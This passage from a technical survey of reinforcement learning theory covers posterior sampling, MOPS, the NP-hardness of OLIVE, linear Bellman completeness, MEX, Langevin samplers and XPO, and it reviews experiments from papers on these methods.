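This coefficient is never larger than the one for regret. In the example above, a PAC learner would need only one episode, and the revealing arm's zero reward would not count.

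For every class and every algorithm, there is a true model for which the output policy's expected shortfall is at least a constant times a local version of this coefficient. In the local version, the opponent may choose only models within a radius of order $\gamma/T$ of a reference model. For tabular problems, this gives the known lower bound of order $\sqrt{HSA/T}$.

The three algorithms have a tabular regret upper bound of $\sqrt{S^3A^2H^3T}$, which exceeds the optimal $\sqrt{HSAT}$ by a factor of $HS\sqrt{A}$. With ten states, four actions and ten steps, this factor is 200. However, the algorithms do not require advance knowledge that the problem is tabular.

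### The price of a correct model

None of the three theorems assumes completeness, because model realizability already provides a class containing the required Bellman updates. This class consists of all functions obtained by applying the Bellman operator of one model in $\mathcal{M}$ to the optimal Q-function of another. Since the true model is in $\mathcal{M}$, the class contains the true Bellman update of every candidate Q-function. It could serve as GOLF's comparison class $\mathcal{G}_h$, and the logarithm of its size is at most $2\log|\mathcal{M}|$.

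The assumption is also more demanding because a correct model must predict everything in the next state, including details that do not affect reward. Suppose a state contains 1,000 binary background features, each equal to 1 with one of ten possible probabilities. They influence neither the rewards nor the rest of the state, so $Q^\star$ ignores them. If this is not known in advance, the model class must be $10^{1000}$ times as large, which adds about 2,300 to $\log|\mathcal{M}|$. If the relevant part of the state requires 1,000 models, the regret bound grows by a factor of about 18, even if the coefficient stays the same.

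Methods based on value functions don't need to estimate the full transition distribution. LSVI-UCB, for example, avoids doing so in linear MDPs. *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* adapts the coefficient to such methods, but its squared-error version again requires completeness.

Detailed models can also reduce the amount of data needed. In a factored MDP, the state is a list of variables, and each variable's next value depends on only a few of the others. *Model-based RL with Optimistic Posterior Sampling* cites a result by Sun and colleagues that model-based learning can need exponentially fewer episodes in factored MDPs than model-free learning. A model-based learner can check each variable's transitions separately, whereas a value function combines all of them in one number. MOPS can use this structure by scoring the likelihood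 of each variable separately.

### Collecting data with MOPS

The original version of MOPS picks a random step $h$ in each episode and updates the posterior only with the transition at that step. How the learner reaches step $h$ depends on the type of problem. In the table, $M$ and $M'$ are independent posterior draws, and $d$ is the dimension of a factorisation like the one used to define Bellman rank. The last row also requires the errors to be linear in $m$ action features, which the learner need not know. The episode counts treat other constants of the class as fixed.

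| Problem | Policy before step $h$ | Action at step $h$ | Episodes for accuracy $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-type | $\pi_M$ | From $\pi_M$ | $H^2d\log\lvert\mathcal{M}\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ |
| V-type, $A$ actions | $\pi_M$ | Uniformly random | $H^2dA\log\lvert\mathcal{M}\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ |
| V-type, many actions | $\pi_M$ | From $\pi_{M'}$ | $H^4d^2m\log\lvert\mathcal{M}\rvert/\varepsilon^4$ |

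In Q-type problems the policy does not depend on $h$, so the learner can play whole episodes and use all $H$ transitions, as in the version that Chen and colleagues analyse. The theorem then bounds the regret of the policies the learner follows. In V-type problems the theorem gives only a PAC guarantee, as for TS3.

For V-type problems with $A$ actions, an earlier algorithm by Sun and colleagues repeatedly searches for an optimistic model consistent with past data. It needs on the order of $H^3d^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, up to logarithmic factors, and MOPS needs fewer by a factor of $dH$. With many actions, the second draw leads to the same slow $1/\varepsilon^4$ rate as in TS3. But MOPS does not need TS3's inner sampler, because the likelihood has no double-sampling problem.

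MOPS requires the user to choose the right row of the table. Explorative E2D, by Chen and colleagues, instead finds the exploration policy by solving the minimax problem, minimising over $p_{\mathrm{exp}}$ and $p_{\mathrm{out}}$ together in each episode. For V-type problems, it needs order $1/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, compared with $1/\varepsilon^3$ in the earlier analysis based on the regret coefficient. For transitions of rank $d$ with unknown features and $A$ actions, it needs order $dAH^2\log|\mathcal{M}|/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, the same as MOPS with uniformly random actions. The user doesn't have to specify where to randomise, but the learner must solve a harder optimisation problem in every episode.

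## Computation and experiments

The guarantees so far are stated in terms of episodes and don't account for the learner's computation time between them. Some methods need a few regressions between episodes, while others have no known polynomial-time procedure for this computation, even when every candidate is a linear function.

### What the learner must solve

| Method | Problem to solve | Main obstacle |
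|---|---|---|
| LSVI-UCB, RLSVI | $H$ least-squares regressions, with a bonus or Gaussian noise | None in linear MDPs |
| PSRL | A draw of one model, then optimal planning in it | Planning, when states are continuous |
| GOLF | A joint search over $H$ functions under squared-error constraints | The constraints are not convex |
| OLIVE | The same search under average-error constraints | NP-hard even in tabular problems |
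| Conditional posterior sampling | A joint draw of $H$ functions from a non-Gaussian posterior | Each function's distribution depends on the next |
| MOPS | A draw of one model, weighted by its optimal value | Finding each model's weight requires planning |
| E2D-TA | A minimax problem over policies and models | The opponent may choose any model in the class |

A computer can check a thousand candidates one by one. But a class with 100 parameters, each on a grid of ten values, has $10^{100}$ members, which is too many to enumerate. The regret bound depends on the natural logarithm of this number, which is only about 230, so the size of the class adds little to the bound.

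The maximum over actions makes GOLF's search hard even for linear functions. Suppose a next state has two actions with features $1$ and $-1$. Under weight $v$, the state's best value is $|v|$, so if the reward is zero, a current prediction $w$ has residual $w - |v|$. The pairs $(w,v) = (1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ both have residual $0$, but their midpoint $(1,0)$ has residual $1$. The plausible weights therefore do not form a convex set, so standard convex solvers do not apply.

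PSRL avoids this search but still requires planning. For continuous control with Gaussian-process models, Flynn and colleagues assume an oracle that returns an optimal policy for each sampled model.

### OLIVE's search contains 3-SAT

The clearest negative result is that choosing OLIVE's next policy is NP-hard in tabular problems, even if the learner knows all expectations exactly. Dann, Agarwal and colleagues (2018) prove this in *On Oracle-Efficient PAC RL with Rich Observations* by encoding 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to $n$ variables satisfies $m$ clauses such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$".

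Each variable has two final states, one for true and one for false. One gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. An action called "try $x_i$" leads to either state with equal probability, so OLIVE's test of average errors requires the two predicted values to sum to 1 but does not determine which of them is 1.

Each clause gets a state with seven actions, one for each combination of truth values that makes the clause true. Each action leads with equal probability to the three final states that match its combination, so a clause state can have value 1 only if, for at least one action, all three of those final states have value 1. A last action, "solve", leads from the start to a random clause state. The highest predicted value that passes OLIVE's tests is 1 exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment, so finding the optimistic candidate solves the 3-SAT problem.

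A formula with 50 variables and 200 clauses needs only 301 states. The environment is easy to learn, because a tabular learner can try each variable and record which final state gave a reward. OLIVE averages over the two states and loses that information. The stronger version of the theorem covers constraints that arise in a run of OLIVE, so the hardness does not depend on artificially chosen data.

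The hardness proof still applies when OLIVE can call optimisation routines for cost-sensitive classification, linear programming and least squares. All three run in polynomial time on tabular classes, so an implementation of OLIVE that needed only polynomially many calls would solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, which is impossible unless P = NP.

The same paper gives an algorithm, VALOR, that needs only polynomially many calls to such routines when the hidden states change deterministically. The learner may see a different image on each visit to a hidden state, but it can return there by repeating its actions. VALOR stores a value estimate for each hidden state it finds and optimises policies separately from values. With $M$ hidden states per step, a value class $\mathcal{G}$ and a policy class $\Pi$, it uses order

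$$\frac{M^3H^8A\log(|\mathcal{G}||\Pi|)}{\varepsilon^5}$$

episodes, up to further logarithms. For $M = H = 10$, four actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is $4 \times 10^{16}$ before the logarithms. VALOR is efficient in the formal sense, but this guarantee is far beyond any practical budget.

### Linear classes that are hard for every algorithm

OLIVE's hardness does not rule out a faster algorithm, but a second group of results rules out every fast algorithm for certain linear classes. When $Q^\star$ and $V^\star$ are both linear in known features, BiLin-UCB needs only polynomially many episodes. Yet Kane and Lovett (2022) prove in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* that no randomized polynomial-time algorithm learns all such problems unless NP = RP, which would mean that randomized algorithms can solve every NP problem in polynomial time. The result holds even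 with deterministic transitions and a constant number of actions.

Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, strengthen the bound under the randomized exponential time hypothesis, which states that 3-SAT takes exponential time even for randomized algorithms. With three actions, no algorithm can then succeed with probability 0.9 in time

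$$\exp\left(\tilde{O}\left(\min\{d^{1/4}, H^{1/4}\}\right)\right),$$

where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The best known algorithms take time of order $\exp(\min\{d, \sqrt{H}\})$, again up to logarithms in the exponent.

In their construction, a state records an assignment to the variables of a formula, and the learner's actions change variables. The learner earns a substantial reward only by reaching a satisfying assignment quickly. Otherwise the final reward is 1 with exponentially small probability, so the learner sees only zeros unless it plays exponentially many episodes. The argument depends on the rewards being noisy. If they were deterministic, the learner could observe their tiny values directly, and an earlier algorithm would solve the problem in time of order $dH$.

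Requiring more value functions to be linear does not necessarily make learning tractable. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* (2025) proves that finding a policy within 0.05 of optimal is NP-hard even when a whole set of greedy policies have linear Q-functions. However, *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) learns efficiently when every policy has a linear Q-function and transitions are deterministic.

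### Efficient algorithms under linear Bellman completeness

Linear Bellman completeness requires the Bellman update of every linear function to be linear. It is weaker than the linear MDP assumption, under which the update of every function is linear. GOLF needs polynomially many episodes under linear Bellman completeness, but it remains open whether any algorithm also runs in polynomial time in general.

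LSVI-UCB does not carry over because its bonus is not linear, so the next regression may be unable to represent the Bellman update of a value function that includes the bonus. Capping the values causes the same problem.

Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions*, construct special bonuses whose Bellman updates are linear. Their algorithm, PSDP-UCB, uses

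$$\left(\frac{HdA}{\varepsilon}\right)^{O(A)}$$

episodes and computing steps, which is polynomial for any fixed number of actions. With $H = d = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and taking the constant in the exponent to be 1, the bound is $4 \times 10^6$ for two actions and $10^{40}$ for ten.

The algorithm also assumes a bound on the length of the coefficient vectors, which can fail because a Bellman update can lengthen the vector. Suppose 100 first-step states all lead to one state that gives a reward of 1, and each state has its own feature. The second-step values have one coefficient of 1 and the first-step values have 100 such coefficients, so the length grows from 1 to 10. Wu, Sekhari and colleagues (2024) show in *Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics* that the growth can be arbitrarily large with less regular features.

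This growth is also a problem for randomized methods, since noise large enough to make the values optimistic can grow exponentially over the episode. Wu and colleagues therefore perturb only the directions in which the learner has no data. When transitions are deterministic, this noise does not affect a trajectory that stays within the span of past data. Across all episodes, trajectories can leave that span at most $d$ times at each of the $H$ steps, so the noise affects at most $dH$ episodes, however large it is.

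With random rewards and starting states, the regret is of order

$$d^2H^{1.5}\sqrt{T} + d^{2.5}H^{2.5}.$$

The leading term is $d/\sqrt{H}$ times GOLF's rate for linear functions, which is about three times that rate when $d = H = 10$. But the algorithm needs an oracle that maximises a linear function over the features of all states and actions. A learner that discovers states only by visiting them may be unable to implement this oracle.

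In 2026, Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo removed that oracle in *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions*. Their algorithm first explores one step at a time. At each step, it searches for a policy that reaches features outside the subspace found so far and adds a new direction, at most $d$ times. To determine when its data cover a subspace, it uses the fact that among $n+1$ independent draws from any distribution on $\mathbb{R}^d$, the last one falls outside the span of the others with probability at most $d/(n+1)$. With $d = 10$ and $n = 999$, this bound is 1%.

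The algorithm then estimates the mean rewards and plans with the estimates. Because the estimates contain no noise and transitions are deterministic, least squares solves the planning regressions exactly on the covered directions, even if the coefficients are very large. The learner only has to find the best action in a given state, which it can do by enumeration when there are few actions. But estimating the rewards alone takes order $d^5H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, or about $10^{10}$ for $d = H = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, before constants and logarithms.

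| Algorithm | Transitions | Restriction | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRANCIS (Zanette and colleagues) | Random | Policies must be able to reach every feature direction | PAC |
| PSDP-UCB | Random | Cost exponential in $A$, bounded coefficients | PAC |
| Wu and colleagues | Deterministic | Oracle over the features of all states and actions | Regret |
| Mhammedi and colleagues | Deterministic | Oracle for the best action in a given state | PAC |

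### Why sampling is not known to be easier

Posterior sampling replaces GOLF's constrained search with a random draw. This saves time in simple cases, because sampling from a Gaussian or Dirichlet posterior is fast. But conditional posterior sampling has no known efficient exact sampler, and Agrawal and colleagues list it as computationally intractable.

The feel-good term can turn a simple posterior into one with several peaks. Take a single weight $w$ with a standard Gaussian posterior, and two actions with features 1 and $-1$. The highest predicted reward is $|w|$, so the feel-good posterior is proportional to

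$$\exp\left(-\frac{w^2}{2} + \lambda|w|\right).$$

The density has peaks at $\lambda$ and $-\lambda$. For $\lambda = 4$, it is about 3,000 times as high at each peak as at zero. A sampler that moves in small steps can therefore stay near one peak for a long time and miss the other.

Sampling can also be as hard as optimisation. If we multiply both $\lambda$ and $\eta$ by a large number, the draws concentrate on the candidates that maximise the exponent, so a sampler that was fast for every class and every choice of these weights could also find the maximiser quickly. This gives no reason to expect an easy general solution, though it does not prove that sampling is intractable at the weights the regret theorem uses.

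### MEX: one objective instead of a confidence set

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Maximize to Explore*, drop both the constraint and the random draw. Their algorithm, MEX, follows the greedy policy of

$$f^t = \arg\max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \left\{ f_1(s_1) - \omega\, D_t(f) \right\}, \qquad D_t(f) = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\left[L_h(f_h,f_{h+1}) - \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}_h} L_h(g,f_{h+1})\right].$$

$D_t(f)$ adds up the excess losses that GOLF compares with its radius. A candidate that fits the data badly can now be chosen if its predicted reward is high enough to compensate. The weight $\omega$ is fixed in advance, whereas turning GOLF's constraint into a penalty would require a new multiplier in every episode.

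MEX is also close to conditional posterior sampling. With a uniform prior, the logarithm of the conditional posterior is approximately $\lambda f_1(s_1) - \eta D_t(f)$, up to a constant and the difference between a soft and an exact minimum. If $\omega = \eta/\lambda$, MEX follows the candidate with the highest posterior weight, while conditional posterior sampling draws a candidate at random from the posterior.

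The three candidates from the first section, $A = (0.9, 0.2)$, $B = (0.4, 0.8)$ and the true $C = (0.4, 0.6)$, illustrate how the penalty works when $\omega = 0.15$ and there is no noise. MEX starts with $A$, and each pull of action 1 lowers $A$'s score by $0.15 \times 0.25 = 0.0375$. After three pulls the score is 0.79, below $B$'s score of 0.8. MEX then follows $B$, whose score falls by 0.006 per pull of action 2, and switches to $C$ after 34 pulls of action 2. The total regret is 0.6.

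The theory suggests a smaller weight. Ignoring constants, it is about 0.019 for 1,000 rounds, $\delta = 0.05$ and an eluder coefficient of 4. With this weight, $A$ lasts 21 rounds and the regret is 4.2.

The regret proof needs only a few lines. $Q^\star$ is one of the candidates, so the maximiser scores at least as high:

$$V_1^\star(s_1) - f_1^t(s_1) \le \omega\left[D_t(Q^\star) - D_t(f^t)\right] \le \omega\left(\iota - cP_t\right).$$

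Here $P_t$ is the sum of the expected squared Bellman errors of $f^t$ under earlier policies, $c$ is a constant, and $\iota$ is of order $H\log(HT/\delta) + \log|\mathcal{F}|$ for values of constant size. A candidate that promises too little must therefore fit the past well. If $K$ is the generalized eluder coefficient, the total prediction error is at most

$$c\,\omega\sum_{t=1}^{T} P_t + \frac{K}{4c\,\omega}$$

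plus a burn-in term. Adding the two bounds cancels the past errors. With $\omega$ of order $\sqrt{K/(\iota T)}$, the regret is of order

$$\sqrt{K\,\iota\,T}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Conditional posterior sampling has a similar rate, but only in expectation.

The theorem assumes realizability, a low generalized eluder coefficient and, for value functions, a general form of completeness. It also assumes that the learner finds the exact maximiser. Removing the constraint does not make the objective concave, and for value functions the objective still contains a minimum over $g$. A version for models avoids this minimum by using the negative log-likelihood as its loss, but it optimises the model and the policy jointly. The practical advantage of MEX is that researchers can apply gradient methods for neural networks directly to a single objective.

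### Langevin sampling of feel-good posteriors

Langevin Monte Carlo turns gradient descent into a sampler. To sample from a density proportional to $e^{-L(w)}$, it repeats the update

$$w \leftarrow w - \tau \nabla L(w) + \sqrt{2\tau}\,\xi, \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

The gradient moves the weights towards a good fit, and the noise keeps them moving. For a standard Gaussian, where $L(w) = w^2/2$, a step size of $\tau = 0.1$ gives $w \leftarrow 0.9w + 0.447\xi$. Starting from $w = 10$, the mean falls to about 1.2 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. The variance settles at 1.05 instead of 1 because the step size is finite. The underdamped version adds momentum, which often reaches the target distribution faster.

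LSVI-ASE, by Ishfaq and colleagues, uses this sampler in the backward pass of least-squares value iteration to draw each step's weights instead of fitting them. Each draw comes from a normalised distribution, so the algorithm doesn't need to compute the denominator in conditional posterior sampling.

For general classes, their regret theorem takes the bound for exact sampling and adds

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\frac{\eta\, b^2H(t-1)}{4\lambda} + b\right)\delta_t,$$

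where candidate values lie between 0 and $b-1$, and $\delta_t$ is the total variation distance between the distribution that the algorithm samples and the exact posterior. Early errors matter less, because the factor grows with $t$. In a linear MDP, keeping this term below the main regret requires $\delta_t$ of order $d/T$, or $10^{-5}$ for ten features and a million episodes.

Underdamped Langevin sampling needs order $\kappa^{1.5}H^2T^2/\sqrt{d}$ gradient evaluations in total, as in the table of rates for linear MDPs, and plain Langevin sampling needs order $\kappa^3H^3T^3/d$, where $\kappa$ bounds the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the squared loss. With $\kappa = d = H = 10$ and 1,000 episodes, that is about $10^9$ and $10^{14}$ evaluations, before constants and logarithms. The curvature condition applies to the squared loss but not to the feel-good term, which can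 create separate peaks, as in the example above.

Conditional posterior sampling draws all $H$ functions jointly, but LSVI-ASE draws them backward from the last step and applies the feel-good factor only at step 1, so the factor cannot influence the functions for later steps. Suppose Zhang's two-action example is the second step of an episode whose first step has one action and no reward. With 1,000 candidates, an exact backward pass has a 1/1000 chance of drawing the true second-step function in each episode until it first does so, however large $\lambda$ is. A joint draw would favour that function from the start.

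Ishfaq and colleagues bound $\delta_t$ by the sum of the sampling errors at the individual steps, which leaves out the difference between the joint posterior and the distribution that the backward pass samples from. The stated rate for linear MDPs is therefore better supported for a joint draw than for the backward pass that the algorithm runs. A fast sampler for the joint posterior would close this gap, but nobody has found one.

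### Ensembles as a rough posterior

Deep reinforcement learning often replaces the posterior with an ensemble, a small collection of networks with different random starting weights or training data. Bootstrapped DQN, for example, trains several Q-networks and follows one, chosen at random, for a whole episode. Sampling is then trivial, but training computation and storage grow with the number of networks.

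An ensemble can represent only as many hypotheses as it has members. In Zhang's example with 1,000 equally likely candidates, ten independent draws from the prior include the true one with probability about 1%. If the true one is not among them, action 1 looks best under all ten, and the data from taking it give no reason to change any of them. New draws from the posterior would eventually include the true candidate.

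The result that about $d\log T$ models suffice for linear bandits relies on linear structure and carefully scaled perturbations. Liu and colleagues note that ensemble methods lack guarantees beyond tabular and linear problems. Disagreement between networks can still be a useful signal of uncertainty, but it does not provide a confidence bound.

### Penalised optimism in language-model training

Preference training for language models has a convenient form of the MEX objective. The learner again sees only comparisons, here between two responses to a prompt. The usual objective rewards good responses and charges $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. If $\pi$ is the optimal policy for a reward function $r$, then for every prompt $x$ and response $y$

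$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + V_r(x),$$

where $V_r(x)$ is the optimal value of the penalised objective. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this identity to fit $\pi$ to preferences without a separate reward model. Averaging it over responses from the reference model gives

$$V_r(x) - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r(x,y)] = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\right).$$

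The left-hand side is the improvement over the reference model predicted under $r$. An optimistic learner can therefore favour large predicted improvements by lowering the probability of responses that the reference model generates. For example, let $\beta = 0.1$, and suppose the reference model gives two responses probability 0.5 each, while the candidate policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The implied rewards differ by 0.22, and the predicted improvement is 0.051.

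Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), which Xie, Foster and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds this term to the DPO loss with a fixed weight. The DPO loss measures the fit to past preferences, just as the squared loss in MEX measures the fit to past data. The learner needs no confidence set or separate uncertainty estimate, because the policy encodes the reward function.

The XPO guarantee assumes that the policy class contains the optimal policy, that the probability ratios between policies in the class and the reference model are bounded, and that some distribution covers the responses of all policies in the class reasonably well. The bound grows exponentially with the range of rewards. As with MEX, training a real language model by gradient descent only approximates the optimisation in the theorem.

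### Experiments with exact or nearly exact posteriors

The original paper on PSRL by Osband and colleagues compares it with UCRL2, which plans optimistically over confidence intervals for rewards and transition probabilities. One task is RiverSwim, a chain of six states in which the learner can swim left with the current to a small reward or right against it to a larger one. With fixed-length episodes, PSRL's total regret was about 69, against 1,260 for UCRL2. On randomly generated tabular problems, total regret was about 10,400 for PSRL and 59,200 for UCRL2.

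This experiment tests the analysed sampler with exact posterior draws. The result is good evidence against UCRL2's wide confidence intervals, but weaker evidence against optimism in general, because UCBVI, which uses tighter bonuses, came later.

Agrawal and colleagues test their Q-learning method, which uses Gaussian posteriors, on a chain problem and compare it with Q-learning with confidence bonuses, RandQL (which randomizes learning rates) and RLSVI. Their method performs best. However, they run a "vanilla" version with a simpler target than the one in their theorem, so the experiment does not test the exact algorithm they analysed.

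The broadest comparison of feel-good sampling with plain Thompson sampling is a 2025 benchmark by Anand and Liaw, *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits*. It covers eleven real and synthetic bandit problems, several Markov chain Monte Carlo samplers, and linear, logistic and neural reward models. The feel-good versions generally beat plain Thompson sampling in linear and logistic bandits but tended to do worse in neural ones. Larger bonuses helped when the samples were accurate but hurt when sampling noise dominated. The linear experiments are close to Zhang's setting, while the neural ones test an approximation that has no comparable guarantee.

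### Experiments with deep networks

Ishfaq and colleagues test their samplers with deep Q-networks (DQNs) on the N-chain, a row of $N$ states. The learner starts in the second state and moves left or right for $N+9$ steps. The reward is 0.001 at the left end and 1 at the right end, so the best possible return is about 10. They use chains of 25, 50, 75 and 100 states, with 100,000 training steps and 20 random seeds for each. On the longest chain, this allows only about 917 episodes, and a learner that moves at random reaches the right end in fewer than one episode in $10^{20}$.

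The baselines are DQN, Bootstrapped DQN, Noisy-Net (which adds learned noise to the network weights) and an earlier Langevin method, Adam LMCDQN. Their returns fall sharply as the chain gets longer. The underdamped sampler with a feel-good term stays close to the optimal return of 10 at every length. Ishfaq and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each algorithm. For their own methods, they also tuned the feel-good weight and the friction of the underdamped sampler, so they could fit these methods more closely to the task.

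The Atari results are less one-sided. The experiment covers eight games that are hard to explore, with 50 million training frames and five seeds per game. The baselines are the deep Q-learning methods Adam LMCDQN, Noisy-Net, Bootstrapped DQN, Prioritized DQN, C51 and IQN. The new methods are competitive overall, and approximate sampling has its clearest advantages in Gravitar and Venture. In Alien, performance changes little with the feel-good weight unless the weight is very large. The underdamped sampler without a feel-good term collapses when its friction is very high or very low.

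Both experiments approximate the analysed algorithm. The networks are nonlinear, and the samplers use adaptive gradient terms that the theorem does not cover. The samplers take four Langevin steps per update on the N-chain and one on Atari, whereas the theory requires about a million gradient evaluations per episode in the linear MDP example above, even with the faster sampler. The good results on the N-chain are therefore evidence that combining noisy gradients with optimism works in practice, but they do not confirm the regret bound.

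Liu and colleagues build two deep-learning versions of MEX and test them on sparse-reward tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator for control problems such as robot locomotion. The model-free version modifies TD3, which trains a policy network alongside value networks, and the model-based version modifies MBPO, which also learns a model of the dynamics. The researchers report that MEX outperforms the baselines by a stable margin in various environments. Gradient training does not guarantee the exact maximiser that the MEX theorem requires, so these experiments also test an approximation. But they show that the penalised objective can be implemented in standard deep-learning code, whereas nobody has a practical way to search GOLF's confidence set exactly.
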